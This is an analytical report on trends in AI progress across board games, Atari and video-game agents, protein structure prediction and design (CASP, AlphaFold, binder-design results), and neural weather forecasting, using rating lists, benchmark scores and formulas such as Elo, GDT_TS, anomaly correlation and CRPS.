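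Two volunteer groups, CCRL and CEGT, keep their own rating lists. rebel13.nl's *ELO progression measured by year* gives the best rating on each list from 2006 to October 2021, for programs running on one processor.

| Period | Points gained, CCRL | Points gained, CEGT |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2009 | 130 | 113 |
| 2009–2012 | 111 | 151 |
| 2012–2015 | 99 | 152 |
| 2015–2018 | 124 | 136 |
| 2018–2021 | 121 | 226 |
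| Total | 585 | 778 |

On the CCRL list, the odds of winning roughly doubled in every three-year period. Almost all of this happened without deep learning. DeepMind's AlphaZero, a neural-network program, beat Stockfish in 2017, but it ran on specialised chips and DeepMind never released it. Stockfish still judged positions by hand-written rules. In August 2020 its developers added a small neural network, called NNUE, that runs quickly on an ordinary processor. The Chessprogramming wiki records a sharp rise in their test results immediately afterwards.

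The best CEGT rating rose by 125 points in 2020, more than in any other year of the series. The average for the other years was 47, so the switch to neural evaluation added as much as two to three years of ordinary progress. Rybka 3 had added 107 points in 2008 without a neural network. On the CCRL list, the gain for 2020 was only 38 points, slightly below average.

### How draws compress the ratings

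The two lists disagree about 2020 mainly because they treat draws differently. Draws are now very common. In *Diary STC rating list*, Schröder tested a January 2026 version of Stockfish in 27,000 games against other strong programs. It won 8,937, lost 1,358 and drew 16,705. If a draw counts as half a win, it scored 64%, equivalent to a lead of 100 Elo points. If draws are excluded, it won 6.6 games for every loss, equivalent to a lead of 327 points.

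Elo ratings have no upper limit in theory, but in chess they seem to have one in practice. The better both players are, the more games they draw, because chess is probably a draw with perfect play. A program that never loses but draws nine games out of ten scores only 55%, which gives it a lead of 35 Elo points. If today's best programs could already draw most of their games against a perfect player, that player would be rated only slightly above them.

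The experiment with Stockfish 8 shows the same flattening. When the program examined about 17 million positions per move, halving its thinking time cost 14 points. At about 8,500 positions per move, another halving cost 335. (The exact pattern depends on the program. An older one, Houdini 3, kept gaining more from extra time.)

The rating formula can compress the gaps further. CCRL uses BayesElo, while CEGT uses Ordo, which is closer to the ordinary Elo calculation. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helped develop the Komodo program, explained in a forum thread started by Schröder (2021), *ELO progression by year, period 2006-2021*, that BayesElo shrinks gaps more as draws become more common. He said the effect had been perhaps 10% a few years earlier, but by 2021 it might have been halving the rating gains of new versions.

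However, Kaufman also found that the gaps between other programs were about a third smaller when they played Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, than on the usual lists. Part of the improvement in conventional programs may therefore be in beating each other. Even if we take a third off both totals, though, the odds doubled more than three times between 2006 and 2021.

Testers now avoid draws by starting from positions that favour White. Each pair of programs plays every opening twice, swapping sides, and the tester can score the two games together. *UHO-Top15 Engines Ratinglist* (Pohl, 2026) reports 120,000 such games, of which White won 49.7% and Black 0.8%. The newest Stockfish was 22 points ahead of version 17.1 when games were scored one at a time, and 68 points ahead when they were scored in pairs.

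### Chess since 2021

Progress on the CEGT list appears to have almost stopped. In February 2026, *CEGT* (Schüle, 2026) rated Stockfish 18 at 3612, only 27 points above the best program of 2021. At the earlier pace, the gain would have been over 200 points. The two ratings are not strictly comparable because the list now uses a different time limit. The program in 39th place was only 46 points behind Stockfish 18. The top programs are also close together in Fischer Random chess, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions. The top ten in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) are within 58 points of each other.

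Stockfish's own tests show very different results. The table lists the gains reported in the announcements of Stockfish 16, 17, 18 and 19, each over the previous major version.

| Version | Year | Elo gain | Pairs of games won for each pair lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2023 | up to 50 | up to 12 |
| 17 | 2024 | up to 46 | up to 4.5 |
| 18 | 2026 | up to 46 | 4 |
| 19 | 2026 | up to 44 | more than 3 |

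These gains add up to as much as 186 points in under four and a half years, or about 42 a year, which is close to the historical rate. They were measured in games against the previous version, under favourable conditions, so they probably overstate the improvement against other opponents. The falling ratio of pairs won to pairs lost also suggests that each new version beats its predecessor less decisively. Still, reports of a standstill have been premature. In December 2025 Pohl predicted in the forum thread *Stockfish 20251130 rocks!* (2025) that Stockfish's progress would soon "stall again", but version 19 followed within a year.

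Measuring the compute needed for a fixed quality of play avoids the problem of draws. According to its developers, Stockfish 17 analyses a game at least six times faster than Stockfish 14 did, with roughly the same quality. The two versions were released just over three years apart, so analysis time halved about every 15 months. This is close to the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown found for image recognition, although the chess figure covers fewer than three halvings.

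Much of this progress comes from persistent trial and error. For Stockfish 15, in 2022, the developers tried nearly 13,000 changes and kept the best 200. Volunteers' computers played about a billion test games in a year.

Chess therefore met most of the working definition of sustained exponential improvement up to 2021, but mainly before deep learning arrived. The best published CEGT rating has risen by about 207 points since 2019, or 1.7 doublings of the odds, and nearly all of that rise came by 2021. The rating lists look close to saturated, but the gains in speed suggest that the programs are still improving.

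### Go and learning by self-play

In Go, deep learning brought a much larger jump. From 2006, Go programs had improved by playing out many random continuations of a game and favouring the moves that most often led to a win. By 2015 the best programs played at the level of strong amateurs, but they needed a head start of about four stones to have a good chance against a professional. DeepMind's AlphaGo combined this kind of search with neural networks. It won 494 of 495 games against other programs, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one.

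On DeepMind's rating scale, the best earlier program had about 1,900 points and the AlphaGo of October 2015 had about 3,100. That difference alone corresponds to ten doublings of the odds of winning. The version that beat Lee had about 3,700 points, and AlphaGo Zero had about 5,200 in October 2017. Go programs gained more points in two years than chess programs had in four decades. DeepMind's later ratings are based largely on games between closely related programs, which can exaggerate gains, but AlphaGo Zero won all 100 of its games against the version that had beaten Lee.

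AlphaGo started by imitating human games. AlphaGo Zero learned only from games against itself, and AlphaZero later extended the method to chess. At each turn, the network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning. A search then looks ahead along those moves and usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen alone. The network plays whole games this way, and training adjusts its weights so that it chooses the search's move without searching and predicts the eventual winner. Later searches start from a stronger network, so play can improve from random to superhuman.

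DeepMind then stopped competing at Go, but others made the method more efficient. In 2019 the developer of KataGo, an open-source program, reported that it needed 50 times less compute than comparable programs. In 2022 researchers trained a weak program to beat KataGo almost every time by luring it into misjudging large circular groups of stones, and human amateurs then learned the same trick.

### How strength depends on compute and board size

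AlphaGo's rise came from both new methods and far more computing power. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, isolated the effect of compute by applying the AlphaZero method to Hex, in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. Hex has very simple rules, and enlarging the board makes it harder. An existing program plays perfectly on boards up to 9 by 9, so Jones could measure how far each network fell short of perfect play.

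Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, saved 2,800 versions of them along the way and had versions play each other 1,024 times per pairing. For a board with sides of length $n$ and training compute $C$, the strongest networks followed

$$\text{Elo} \approx 510\,\log_{10} C - 430\,n - 4400$$

Perfect play counts as zero. The formula applies between the level of random play and perfection, where the line stops.

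Each tenfold increase in compute therefore added about 500 points, and a network with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of their games. Jones points out that a lottery would give the same result if each unit of compute counted as one ticket. In the study by Thompson and colleagues, chess and Go programs gained only about half as many points per tenfold increase. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar power laws for the board games Connect Four and Pentago.

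Each step up in board size required about seven times as much compute for perfect play. Jones could predict results on large boards from results on small ones, and the prediction error fell exponentially as the fit included more small boards. Strength rose smoothly, with no sudden jumps that might mark the discovery of a key idea.

The training runs looked like S-curves. Each network improved slowly, then quickly, then levelled off at a strength that depended on its size. But the best result at each level of compute lay on a nearly straight line, because larger networks overtook smaller ones as those levelled off. Someone watching only one network would have concluded much too early that progress was ending. On these small boards, the line ended because there was nothing left to learn about the game.

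Training compute can also replace compute used during play. On the 9 by 9 board, a network trained with ten times as much compute could search about one-fifteenth as much at each move without losing strength. One can therefore infer little about a program's efficiency from its rating without knowing both amounts.

### Atari and the amount of practice needed

Atari video games have scores instead of opponents. Researchers usually test a program on 57 games and rescale each score so that 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester's result:

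$$\text{human-normalised score} = \frac{\text{program's score} - \text{random score}}{\text{human score} - \text{random score}}$$

They then often report the median over all the games. The series begins with DQN, a DeepMind network whose 2015 version learned from the screen images and the score. The method is called reinforcement learning because the program tries actions and strengthens those that lead to rewards.

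*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) examines how much of the later progress came from more practice. DQN had trained on 200 million frames of each game. By 2020 the most ambitious project used 90 billion, 450 times as many, and the amount had doubled about every seven months. Playing time per game rose from under six weeks to 47.6 years. Parallel simulation made this feasible. MuZero, a 2019 DeepMind program, processed frames 1,900 times faster than DQN.

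The record median score doubled every 12 months with unlimited practice and every 23 months with practice limited to DQN's 200 million frames. Dorner concludes that about half of the progress came from more data, and the rest from better methods and more compute per frame. These rates are rough because there were few records to fit.

For the main analysis, Dorner held the score fixed, as Hernandez and Brown had done for ImageNet, and counted the frames each published program needed to reach it. Sample efficiency doubles when the number of frames halves.

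| Task | Time for sample efficiency to double |
|---|---|
| Atari, matching DQN | 11 months |
| Atari, all four scores tested | 10 to 18 months |
| Simulated bodies, given exact positions and speeds | 5 to 24 months |
| Simulated bodies, given only pictures | 4 to 9 months |

The last two rows are continuous-control tasks, such as making a simulated figure walk or run. Most of the gains came from methods that reuse past experience many times. Some programs also learned to predict what would happen next, or trained on extra tasks that taught them to interpret pictures faster.

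Progress was uneven. In 2016 the Atari record for a given amount of practice barely improved. In 2017 researchers introduced networks that predict the whole range of possible future scores instead of just the average, and a series of improvements followed quickly. Dorner suggests that researchers had used up the easy gains from earlier ideas and needed a new idea to make more. The efficiency record on all 57 games then stood from 2018 until at least the study's end in 2020.

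There are several reasons not to extend these trends very far. Dorner read the figures from published graphs and didn't rerun the programs. Part of the improvement came from researchers starting to care about efficiency. When they retuned Rainbow, a 2017 program, to learn from little data, it became more than ten times as efficient without any new idea, though it also used up to 32 times more compute per frame. And if the fastest trend continued, a simulated figure would learn to walk from a single frame within six and a half years, which is absurd.

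Later work concentrated on the Atari 100k test, which allows only about two hours of practice on each of 26 games. In 2019 the SimPLe program reached a median of about 14% of the human score. EfficientZero reached 109% in 2021. Its developers also reported that it roughly matched DQN's performance with 500 times less data. That is about nine doublings of efficiency in under seven years, or one every nine months, which is at least as fast as Dorner's trend for all 57 games, although the 26 games are an easier selection. By 2024 a successor, EfficientZero V2, had reached a median of about 129%. This gain is smaller, but because the test fixes the amount of practice, it can't show whether the practice needed for a given score kept halving.

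These percentages can also make Atari games look solved when they aren't. DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human testers on all 57 games in 2020, after playing for the equivalent of more than 50 years per game. Fan (2021) objects in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* that the testers were far below the best human players. Measured against human world records, Agent57's mean score was 126%, but a few very high scores can raise a mean even if a program falls short of the record in many games. Fan also notes that Atari games had not existed for 52.7 years, so no human can have needed that much continuous play to set a record.

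### Games that researchers stopped playing

In the most complex video games, the record of progress ends soon after the first major victory. OpenAI's program for Dota 2, a team game of five against five, beat the reigning world champions in April 2019. It then won over 99% of several thousand public games, and OpenAI retired it. It played a simplified version with 17 of the game's more than 100 characters. Later that year, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached a higher rank at StarCraft II than 99.8% of active players, but it had not shown that it could consistently beat the very best. Both games still offered harder tests, such as playing with all of Dota's characters or learning from much less practice. The laboratories mostly moved on instead, so there are no yearly results to show whether progress slowed.

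Programs usually kept improving at games that people kept working on. In the board game Stratego, each player has 40 pieces whose identities are hidden from the opponent. DeepMind's DeepNash reached expert level in 2022 but not the level of the best humans. In 2025 a program called Ataraxos beat the most successful Stratego player in history, after training that cost only a few thousand dollars. Given this result and the continuing gains in chess, a loss of interest explains the missing Dota and StarCraft records better than an end to progress does. This evidence doesn't show that progress in those two games would have been exponential.

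Some researchers turned to agents that must handle many games or very long tasks. One approach is to train an agent inside a world model, a network that predicts what the screen will show after each action. The agent can then practise in the model's predictions instead of the real game. DeepMind's Dreamer 4, from 2025, learned this way from recorded play of Minecraft, a game in which players dig for materials and build tools. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, without practising in the game itself. It used about 100 times less data than an earlier OpenAI agent that had learned from recordings. But it found diamonds in only 0.7% of attempts, so agents can still improve a great deal on this task.

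DeepMind's SIMA 2, also from 2025, follows spoken or written instructions in many commercial 3D games. It roughly doubled its predecessor's success rate and could also practise in new worlds generated by Genie 3, a DeepMind world model. SIMA 2 relies on the Gemini language model for much of its reasoning, so its improvement comes partly from progress in language models. An Atari program like DQN had to learn everything from the screen and the score, so the two systems' results shouldn't be treated as a single trend.

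## Predicting and designing proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the shape it folds into largely determines what it can do. Finding the order of the amino acids is easy, but measuring the shape can take a laboratory months or years, so biologists have tried for decades to compute the shape from the order. They have tested their methods in the same contest since long before deep learning, and they kept holding it after the first big win, unlike the laboratories that moved on from Dota and StarCraft.

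### The CASP contest and its score

The contest, CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), has taken place every two years since 1994. Laboratories that have measured a protein's structure, or are about to, give the organisers its sequence and hold back publication of the structure, so no competing group can have trained on it. The groups submit predicted structures, and independent assessors compare them with the measurements.

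The main score for a single protein is GDT_TS, short for "global distance test, total score". A program lays the predicted structure over the measured one as closely as possible and checks how far each amino acid's central carbon atom is from its measured position:

$$\text{GDT\_TS} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

Here $P_d$ is the percentage of amino acids that are within $d$ ångströms of the right place. An ångström (Å) is a ten-billionth of a metre, which is shorter than a typical bond between two carbon atoms. If 60% of the amino acids are within 1 Å, 80% within 2 Å, 95% within 4 Å and all within 8 Å, the score is about 84. Once every amino acid is within 1 Å, the score is 100 and cannot rise further, even if the prediction becomes more accurate. Researchers usually consider a score of about 90 comparable to a laboratory measurement.

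### The jump from 2016 to 2020

The hardest targets are proteins with no similar known structure to use as a template. The table gives the best group's median score on them.

| Year | Best entry | Median GDT_TS, hardest proteins | Points short of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | several groups' methods | about 40 | 60 |
| 2018 | AlphaFold | 58.9 | 41 |
| 2020 | AlphaFold 2 | 87.0 | 13 |

DeepMind developed both versions of AlphaFold. AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 across all the proteins in the 2020 round. The proteins change every round, so small differences between years mean little, but these differences are large. The best median on the hardest proteins had shown no clear rise in the ten years up to 2016, so one can't sensibly convert AlphaFold 2's gain into years of earlier progress. Within the 2020 round, where groups predicted the same proteins, AlphaFold 2's typical error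 in backbone position was about 1 Å, and the next-best group's was 2.8 Å.

The underlying progress was less sudden than the jump in scores. One step in predicting a protein's structure is to predict which of its amino acids touch each other. On hard proteins, about 27% of the best group's most confident contact predictions were correct in 2014, 47% in 2016 and 70% in 2018. Some groups were already using deep networks for this in 2016. Contact predictions improved for years before they were accurate enough to give the right overall shape.

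The shortfall from 100 halved about 2.2 times in four years, which is fast but fewer than the three halvings needed to meet the working definition. The shortfall could not have kept halving for long, because the measurements are uncertain.

### What AlphaFold 2 changed

Both versions of AlphaFold use evidence from evolution. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often makes a matching mutation in the other advantageous, so the two tend to change together across species. A program can find such pairs in an alignment, a table that lists the sequences of related proteins one under another.

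The 2018 AlphaFold used a network similar to those used for image recognition to predict the distance between each pair of amino acids. A separate procedure then bent the chain until it fitted those distances. AlphaFold 2 replaced both stages with a single network that outputs atomic positions, so training could adjust the whole network to reduce errors in the final structure.

The network works with the alignment and a grid that has an entry for every pair of amino acids. In each of 48 blocks, it updates each using the other. Some updates work on three amino acids at a time, because the distance from A to C has to be consistent with the distances from A to B and from B to C. The last part of the network turns the result into positions. The whole network then runs several more times, with its previous output as an additional input. The network also estimates how accurate each part of the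 structure is.

DeepMind tested versions without some of these components, and no single one accounted for most of the gain. Training took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's specialised chips, which is modest compared with today's large language models. The data took much longer to create. Laboratories had been depositing measured structures in the public Protein Data Bank since 1971, and it held about 170,000 by the time of the 2020 contest. The alignments came from databases with billions of sequences. DeepMind also used an early version of the network to predict structures for about 350,000 more sequences, and added the parts it predicted with high confidence to the training examples.

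AlphaFold 3, from 2024, extended the method to DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. It places the atoms by diffusion, the technique behind many image generators.

### Single proteins since 2020

*Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026) is the organisers' account of CASP16, which took place in 2024. The 110 participating groups submitted over 128,000 predictions for 101 targets. Most of the successful methods used some version of AlphaFold.

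The best structure predictions for single proteins have had little room to improve since 2020. The median of the best scores was already above 90 that year, rose slightly by 2022, and hardly changed by 2024, despite the arrival of AlphaFold 3. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* found no domain (a part of a protein that folds on its own) whose overall fold the predictors had missed. Abriata and Dal Peraro (2025), in *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction*, also consider the problem largely solved, with barely any room to improve predictions of the backbone.

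The organisers think most predictions now agree with experiment as closely as measurement uncertainty allows. The best support for this is that researchers can use predictions to find mistakes in the measurements. In 2024 an assessor used predictions to suggest possible corrections to three experimental structures.

This explanation works less well for large proteins. Assessors scored predictions for 54 proteins or parts of proteins, and for 21 of them the best prediction scored below 90. Eighteen of those 21 came from proteins at least 500 amino acids long. The monomer assessment also lists weaknesses that don't show in the overall fold, such as irregular stretches of the chain and shape changes caused by a neighbouring chain.

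Weaker predictions kept improving after the median stopped rising. AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3, both run as automatic servers, had the same median score in 2024, but AlphaFold 2 scored more than 10 points lower on seven targets. A biologist studying one difficult protein could therefore gain a lot by upgrading, even though the median was unchanged.

### Complexes and antibodies

Many proteins work by attaching to others, so biologists often need the structure of the whole complex. CASP compares the contacts between the chains in the prediction with those in the measured structure. The score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$, as in object detection, but for contacts instead of boxes:

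$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

This score rose sharply between 2020 and 2022, when groups adapted AlphaFold 2 to complexes. It rose again by 2024, to a median of about 0.8 for the best prediction of each target, but some of that gain may have come from easier targets. Kryshtafovych and colleagues have no measurement of the ceiling for complexes, but think it is probably higher than 0.8.

Many predictions failed, which the median does not show. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* classifies more than 30% of the targets as highly challenging, and each participating group predicted only about a quarter of those correctly.

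Many of the difficult targets were antibodies attached to their antigens, the molecules they recognise. An animal can develop a new antibody within weeks of an infection, so the antibody and antigen have no long shared history of matching mutations. *Evaluating Deep Learning Based Structure Prediction Methods on Antibody-Antigen Complexes* describes two ways to address this. One is to generate a very large number of candidate structures and choose among them. The other is to use AlphaFold 3's redesigned network, which doesn't depend on matching mutations.

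The group that did best on antibodies in 2024, kozakovvajda, succeeded on over 60% of them. It combined AlphaFold with docking, an older physics-based method that tries many ways of fitting two molecules together. The result is promising, but the sample is small. According to the organisers, the category had eight targets and scores were poor on three, so one more failure would have reduced the success rate to half. They also say it is unclear how much the docking contributed.

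Choosing the best candidate is a bottleneck for other complexes too. The organisers gave every group about 8,000 AlphaFold structures for many of the targets, but this generally didn't lead to more accurate results. For single proteins, choosing by AlphaFold 2's confidence estimates usually gave a structure within 0.02 of the best available on a scale from 0 to 1. For the contact surfaces in complexes, the best competing method typically chose a structure slightly more than 0.1 below the best available, on a different scale that also runs from 0 to 1. Extra compute can produce more candidates, but it helps only if the program can select the good ones.

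CASP16 also made the task more realistic by initially withholding the number of copies of each chain in a complex, which earlier rounds had always supplied. Many groups worked out the number for about 70% of the targets, usually from related complexes.

### RNA, drugs and changing shapes

Deep learning has not yet had comparable success with RNA, a chain molecule that carries genetic instructions and does many other jobs in cells. CASP16 had 42 RNA targets. When no related structure was available as a template, almost all predictions were poor, and the best deep-learning methods did no better than traditional ones. Predictions showed no apparent improvement since 2022. Most programs found the standard pairings that hold RNA's double helices together but missed the unusual ones that help determine the rest of the shape. For one typical target, the best prediction contained none of the six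 unusual pairs in the measured structure and added one that wasn't there.

RNA may be harder to predict, but the organisers think a lack of examples is the more likely explanation. The Protein Data Bank released only 116 structures containing RNA alone in 2024.

Results were better for ligands, the small molecules that attach to proteins, which include most drugs. Drug companies supplied 228 unpublished complexes for CASP16. AlphaFold 3 beat every competing group and a popular older program, typically placing the ligand's atoms with an error of just over 1 Å. Method developers usually count an error below 2.5 Å as a success. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think a chemist choosing the next compound to make would want 1 Å, which only about half of AlphaFold 3's predictions achieved. These were also fairly easy cases, because the proteins were well-known drug targets and many of the compounds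 contained familiar fragments. The organisers cite another benchmark in which accuracy fell dramatically on unfamiliar complexes.

Predictions of how strongly a ligand binds were much worse. The best rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between predicted and measured strength was 0.42. Ignoring ties, the program put about 71% of pairs of compounds in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions got no better after the organisers gave the groups the measured structures, so accurate structures alone are not enough for this task.

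Many proteins also switch between several shapes. CASP16 had ten targets with distinct alternative shapes, and the assessors counted five as partial successes. Only one of those five involved a fairly accurate prediction of a previously unknown shape.

### Designing new proteins

Protein design is the reverse of prediction. A researcher chooses a job, such as attaching to a particular part of a virus, and looks for a protein that will do it. Researchers usually test design methods by designing small proteins called minibinders, making them in a laboratory and counting how many attach to the target.

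Designing a protein with deep learning typically takes three stages. One network generates a backbone of the right shape, and a second chooses amino acids that should fold into that shape. A structure predictor such as AlphaFold 2 then checks whether they would, and researchers make only the designs that pass. Better structure prediction therefore also improves design.

The table shows some of the main reported results. RFdiffusion comes from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, BindCraft from an academic team led from Lausanne, and Chai-2 from the company Chai Discovery.

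| Year | Method | What it designed | Share that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Rosetta, mainly physics-based | minibinders | well below 1% |
| 2023 | RFdiffusion | minibinders | 19% |
| 2024 | BindCraft | minibinders | 46% on average |
| 2025 | Chai-2 | minibinders | 68% |
| 2025 | Chai-2 | antibodies | 16% |

RFdiffusion's developers estimated that it succeeded about 100 times as often as their earlier method on the same targets, which is between six and seven doublings from a single change of method. From RFdiffusion to Chai-2, the number of minibinders a laboratory had to make for each one that worked fell from about 5.3 to 1.5, a little under two halvings in two years. This number cannot fall below one, so the simple success rate for minibinders is close to its limit. Antibody design has more room to improve, since earlier methods of designing antibodies from scratch mostly succeeded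 less than 1% of the time.

However, these rates can't be read as a trend, because each team chose its own targets, decided how strongly a protein had to attach to count as binding, and screened its designs differently before the laboratory test. BindCraft's rates ranged from 10% to 100% depending on the target. The Swiss company Adaptyv Bio came closer to a fixed test when it held two open contests in 2024 for proteins that bind EGFR, a receptor involved in many cancers. Five of about 200 designs bound in the first contest, and 53 of 400 did in the second, a few months later. This comparison is also imperfect, because some of the later entries were improved versions of known antibodies.

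In 2026 general-purpose language models also began designing proteins. In August Anthropic reported an experiment in which its Claude models chose and ran the specialised tools themselves, and two outside companies made and tested the designs. *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab* (Vonk, 2026) reports that 354 of the 1,320 designs, or 27%, bound their targets, with at least one binder for 14 of the 15 targets that could be measured. The experiment mainly demonstrates skill in operating existing tools.

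OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, from November 2026, describes language models that design proteins on their own by reasoning and writing code. For one target, the model proposed how two proteins might fit together, then wrote a program to search for suitable shapes. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, 35 of the 322 minibinders GPT-6.2 designed, or 10.9%, bound their targets. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) lists 18 hits for the immune protein IL-17A and only one for the receptor TrkA.

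OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-6.2's 10.9% rate is lower than RFdiffusion's 19%, but points out that such rates depend heavily on screening and on the definition of binding. RFdiffusion dates from 2023, so matching it would still leave GPT-6.2 behind the best specialised tools. For AlphaProteo, a specialised system from 2024, DeepMind reported rates from roughly 10% to a third on the same five targets. Specialised models also contributed to GPT-6.2's result by choosing the amino acids and screening the designs.

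GPT-6.2 did much better when it started from proteins that already worked, which is easier than designing a binder from scratch. It redesigned the loops that small antibodies use to grip their target, and 128 of 182 versions (70%) still bound it. On MotifBench, a computer-scored test of building a protein around a given fragment, an unreleased OpenAI model succeeded 43.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion.

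### A plateau or a series of harder problems

Kryshtafovych and colleagues write that "things seem to have stalled in CASP16" and ask whether the deep-learning revolution in their field is over. The record could mean that progress plateaued after one great advance, AlphaFold 2. It could also mean that AlphaFold 2 solved the original problem and researchers have barely begun to make progress on the harder ones they took up next.

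The second reading is more convincing for single proteins, whose scores are already near their ceiling. It also explains the gains in complexes in 2022 and in ligands in 2024, which came from extending the same approach to new tasks, and the rapid progress in design. But complexes improved much less between 2022 and 2024 than in the two years before, even though about a third of them remained very hard to predict, which looks more like a plateau. RNA fits neither reading well, because deep learning has not yet produced the first big step there.

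The amount of data seems to explain this pattern better than the age of the method. The biggest success came where laboratories had measured the most structures, and they have measured very few for RNA. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) offers some further evidence. It reports that general-purpose coding agents predict structures reasonably well with access to databases of sequences and structures, but far less accurately without it.

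The organisers expect more progress, partly from new data. The OpenBind project aims to measure 500,000 protein-ligand complexes in five years, and its August 2026 release contained 717 new structures (Colbert, 2026, *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery*). For RNA, where measurements are slow and expensive, researchers could add a network's own confident predictions to its training examples, as DeepMind did for AlphaFold 2. The organisers also hope for progress from better algorithms and from combining deep learning with physics. The best groups for both RNA and antibodies in 2024 used such combinations.

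The number of predicted structures has grown much faster than their accuracy. DeepMind's public database grew from over 350,000 structures in July 2021 to more than 200 million a year later. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) describes a still larger atlas made with another program, ESMFold2. These totals mostly reflect how long someone ran a finished program, so they are a poor measure of whether prediction is improving.

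The next test was CASP17, whose conference opened in Rome on 30 November 2026. When CASP (2026) announced it, the organizers wrote that the previous results "suggest a performance plateau" and chose categories where deep learning had yet to succeed. They gave antibodies and other immune complexes their own category and planned to use mainly difficult single proteins. The change makes the contest more useful, but it means a lower average score than in 2024 wouldn't show that the methods had got worse.

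In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, an early report from China's state news agency Xinhua, 毛 and 杨 (2026) write that a team from Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects the best of the resulting structures. A first place shows only that the team beat its rivals. The most informative results will be the accuracy on immune complexes and on RNA without templates, since both had much room to improve after 2024.

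## Forecasting weather and simulating physics

Weather forecasters have measured the accuracy of their forecasts in much the same way for over forty years, so we can compare deep learning's contribution with an older trend. To make a conventional forecast, a supercomputer starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, called the analysis, and applies the physical laws of motion and heat in small time steps. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) describes solving the equations at about half a billion points in each step.

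### Turning errors into days

The traditional test uses the 500 hPa height, the altitude at which air pressure has dropped to about half its sea-level value. This is usually around 5.5 kilometres up, and the pattern of high and low values steers storms. Forecasters compare the predicted map with the analysis later made for the same moment. They can calculate a root mean square error in metres, but more often they use the anomaly correlation:

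$$\text{ACC} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, f_i\, a_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i f_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i w_i a_i^2}}$$

Here $f_i$ is how far the forecast at point $i$ departs from the normal value for the time of year, $a_i$ is how far the real atmosphere departed from it, and $w_i$ is the area the point represents. Forecasters first subtract each map's average departure. A perfect forecast scores 100%. Bauer and colleagues consider a forecast useful above 60% and highly accurate above 80%.

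The correlation falls as forecasts extend further ahead, and a forecast counts as useful until the correlation drops below a set threshold. One of the main scores at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) is the lead time at which the correlation for the northern hemisphere outside the tropics falls to 80%.

Forecasters also run an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting points, to estimate probabilities. They score it with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

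$$\text{CRPS} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}[x \ge y]\big)^2\,dx$$

$F(x)$ is the forecast probability that the value will be at most $x$, and $y$ is the value that occurred. The bracket is 1 when $x$ is at least $y$ and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. If the temperature turns out to be 10°C, a single forecast of 9°C has a CRPS of 1 degree, but an ensemble split evenly between 9°C and 11°C has a CRPS of 0.5 degrees because its spread reflects the uncertainty. CRPS also avoids a weakness of the root mean square error, which a single forecast can lower by smoothing out storms whose position is uncertain.

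### One extra day per decade

Bauer and colleagues found that forecasts for three to ten days ahead had improved by about one day per decade over the previous 40 years, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. Simmons and Hollingsworth had measured a similar gain over the decade before their own study, *Some aspects of the improvement in skill of numerical weather prediction*.

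This growth is linear in days, but like Elo points, days can hide an exponential. If a forecast's error starts at $e_0$, doubles every $\tau$ days and makes the forecast useless at $e_{\max}$, the useful length is

$$L = \tau \log_2\frac{e_{\max}}{e_0}$$

If forecast errors grow exponentially, each extra day of useful forecast requires dividing the starting error by the same factor. If errors doubled every two days, gaining one day per decade would mean cutting the starting error by 29% per decade, or halving it every 20 years, which would be a very slow exponential improvement.

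Large forecast errors have become rarer at a similar pace. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of forecasts from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with a large error in temperature near the ground, meaning a CRPS above 5 degrees, fell from about 7% to 3% in 20 years. That is a halving every 16 years.

### Neural forecasts overtake physics

A neural forecasting model learns from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines old observations with a physics-based model. The usual one, ERA5, supplies about 40 years of training data. The network learns to predict the state of the atmosphere from its state some hours earlier, typically 6 to 24. For a longer forecast, it takes its prediction as the next input.

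*WeatherBench* (Rasp, Dueben and colleagues, 2020) gave researchers a common dataset and scoring rules, with simple networks and physics-based forecasts as baselines. The early networks used very coarse grids and were much less accurate than ECMWF's model. Two years later, networks such as Huawei's Pangu-Weather and DeepMind's GraphCast were competing with it at a resolution of 0.25 degrees, or about 28 kilometres at the equator. GraphCast produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute.

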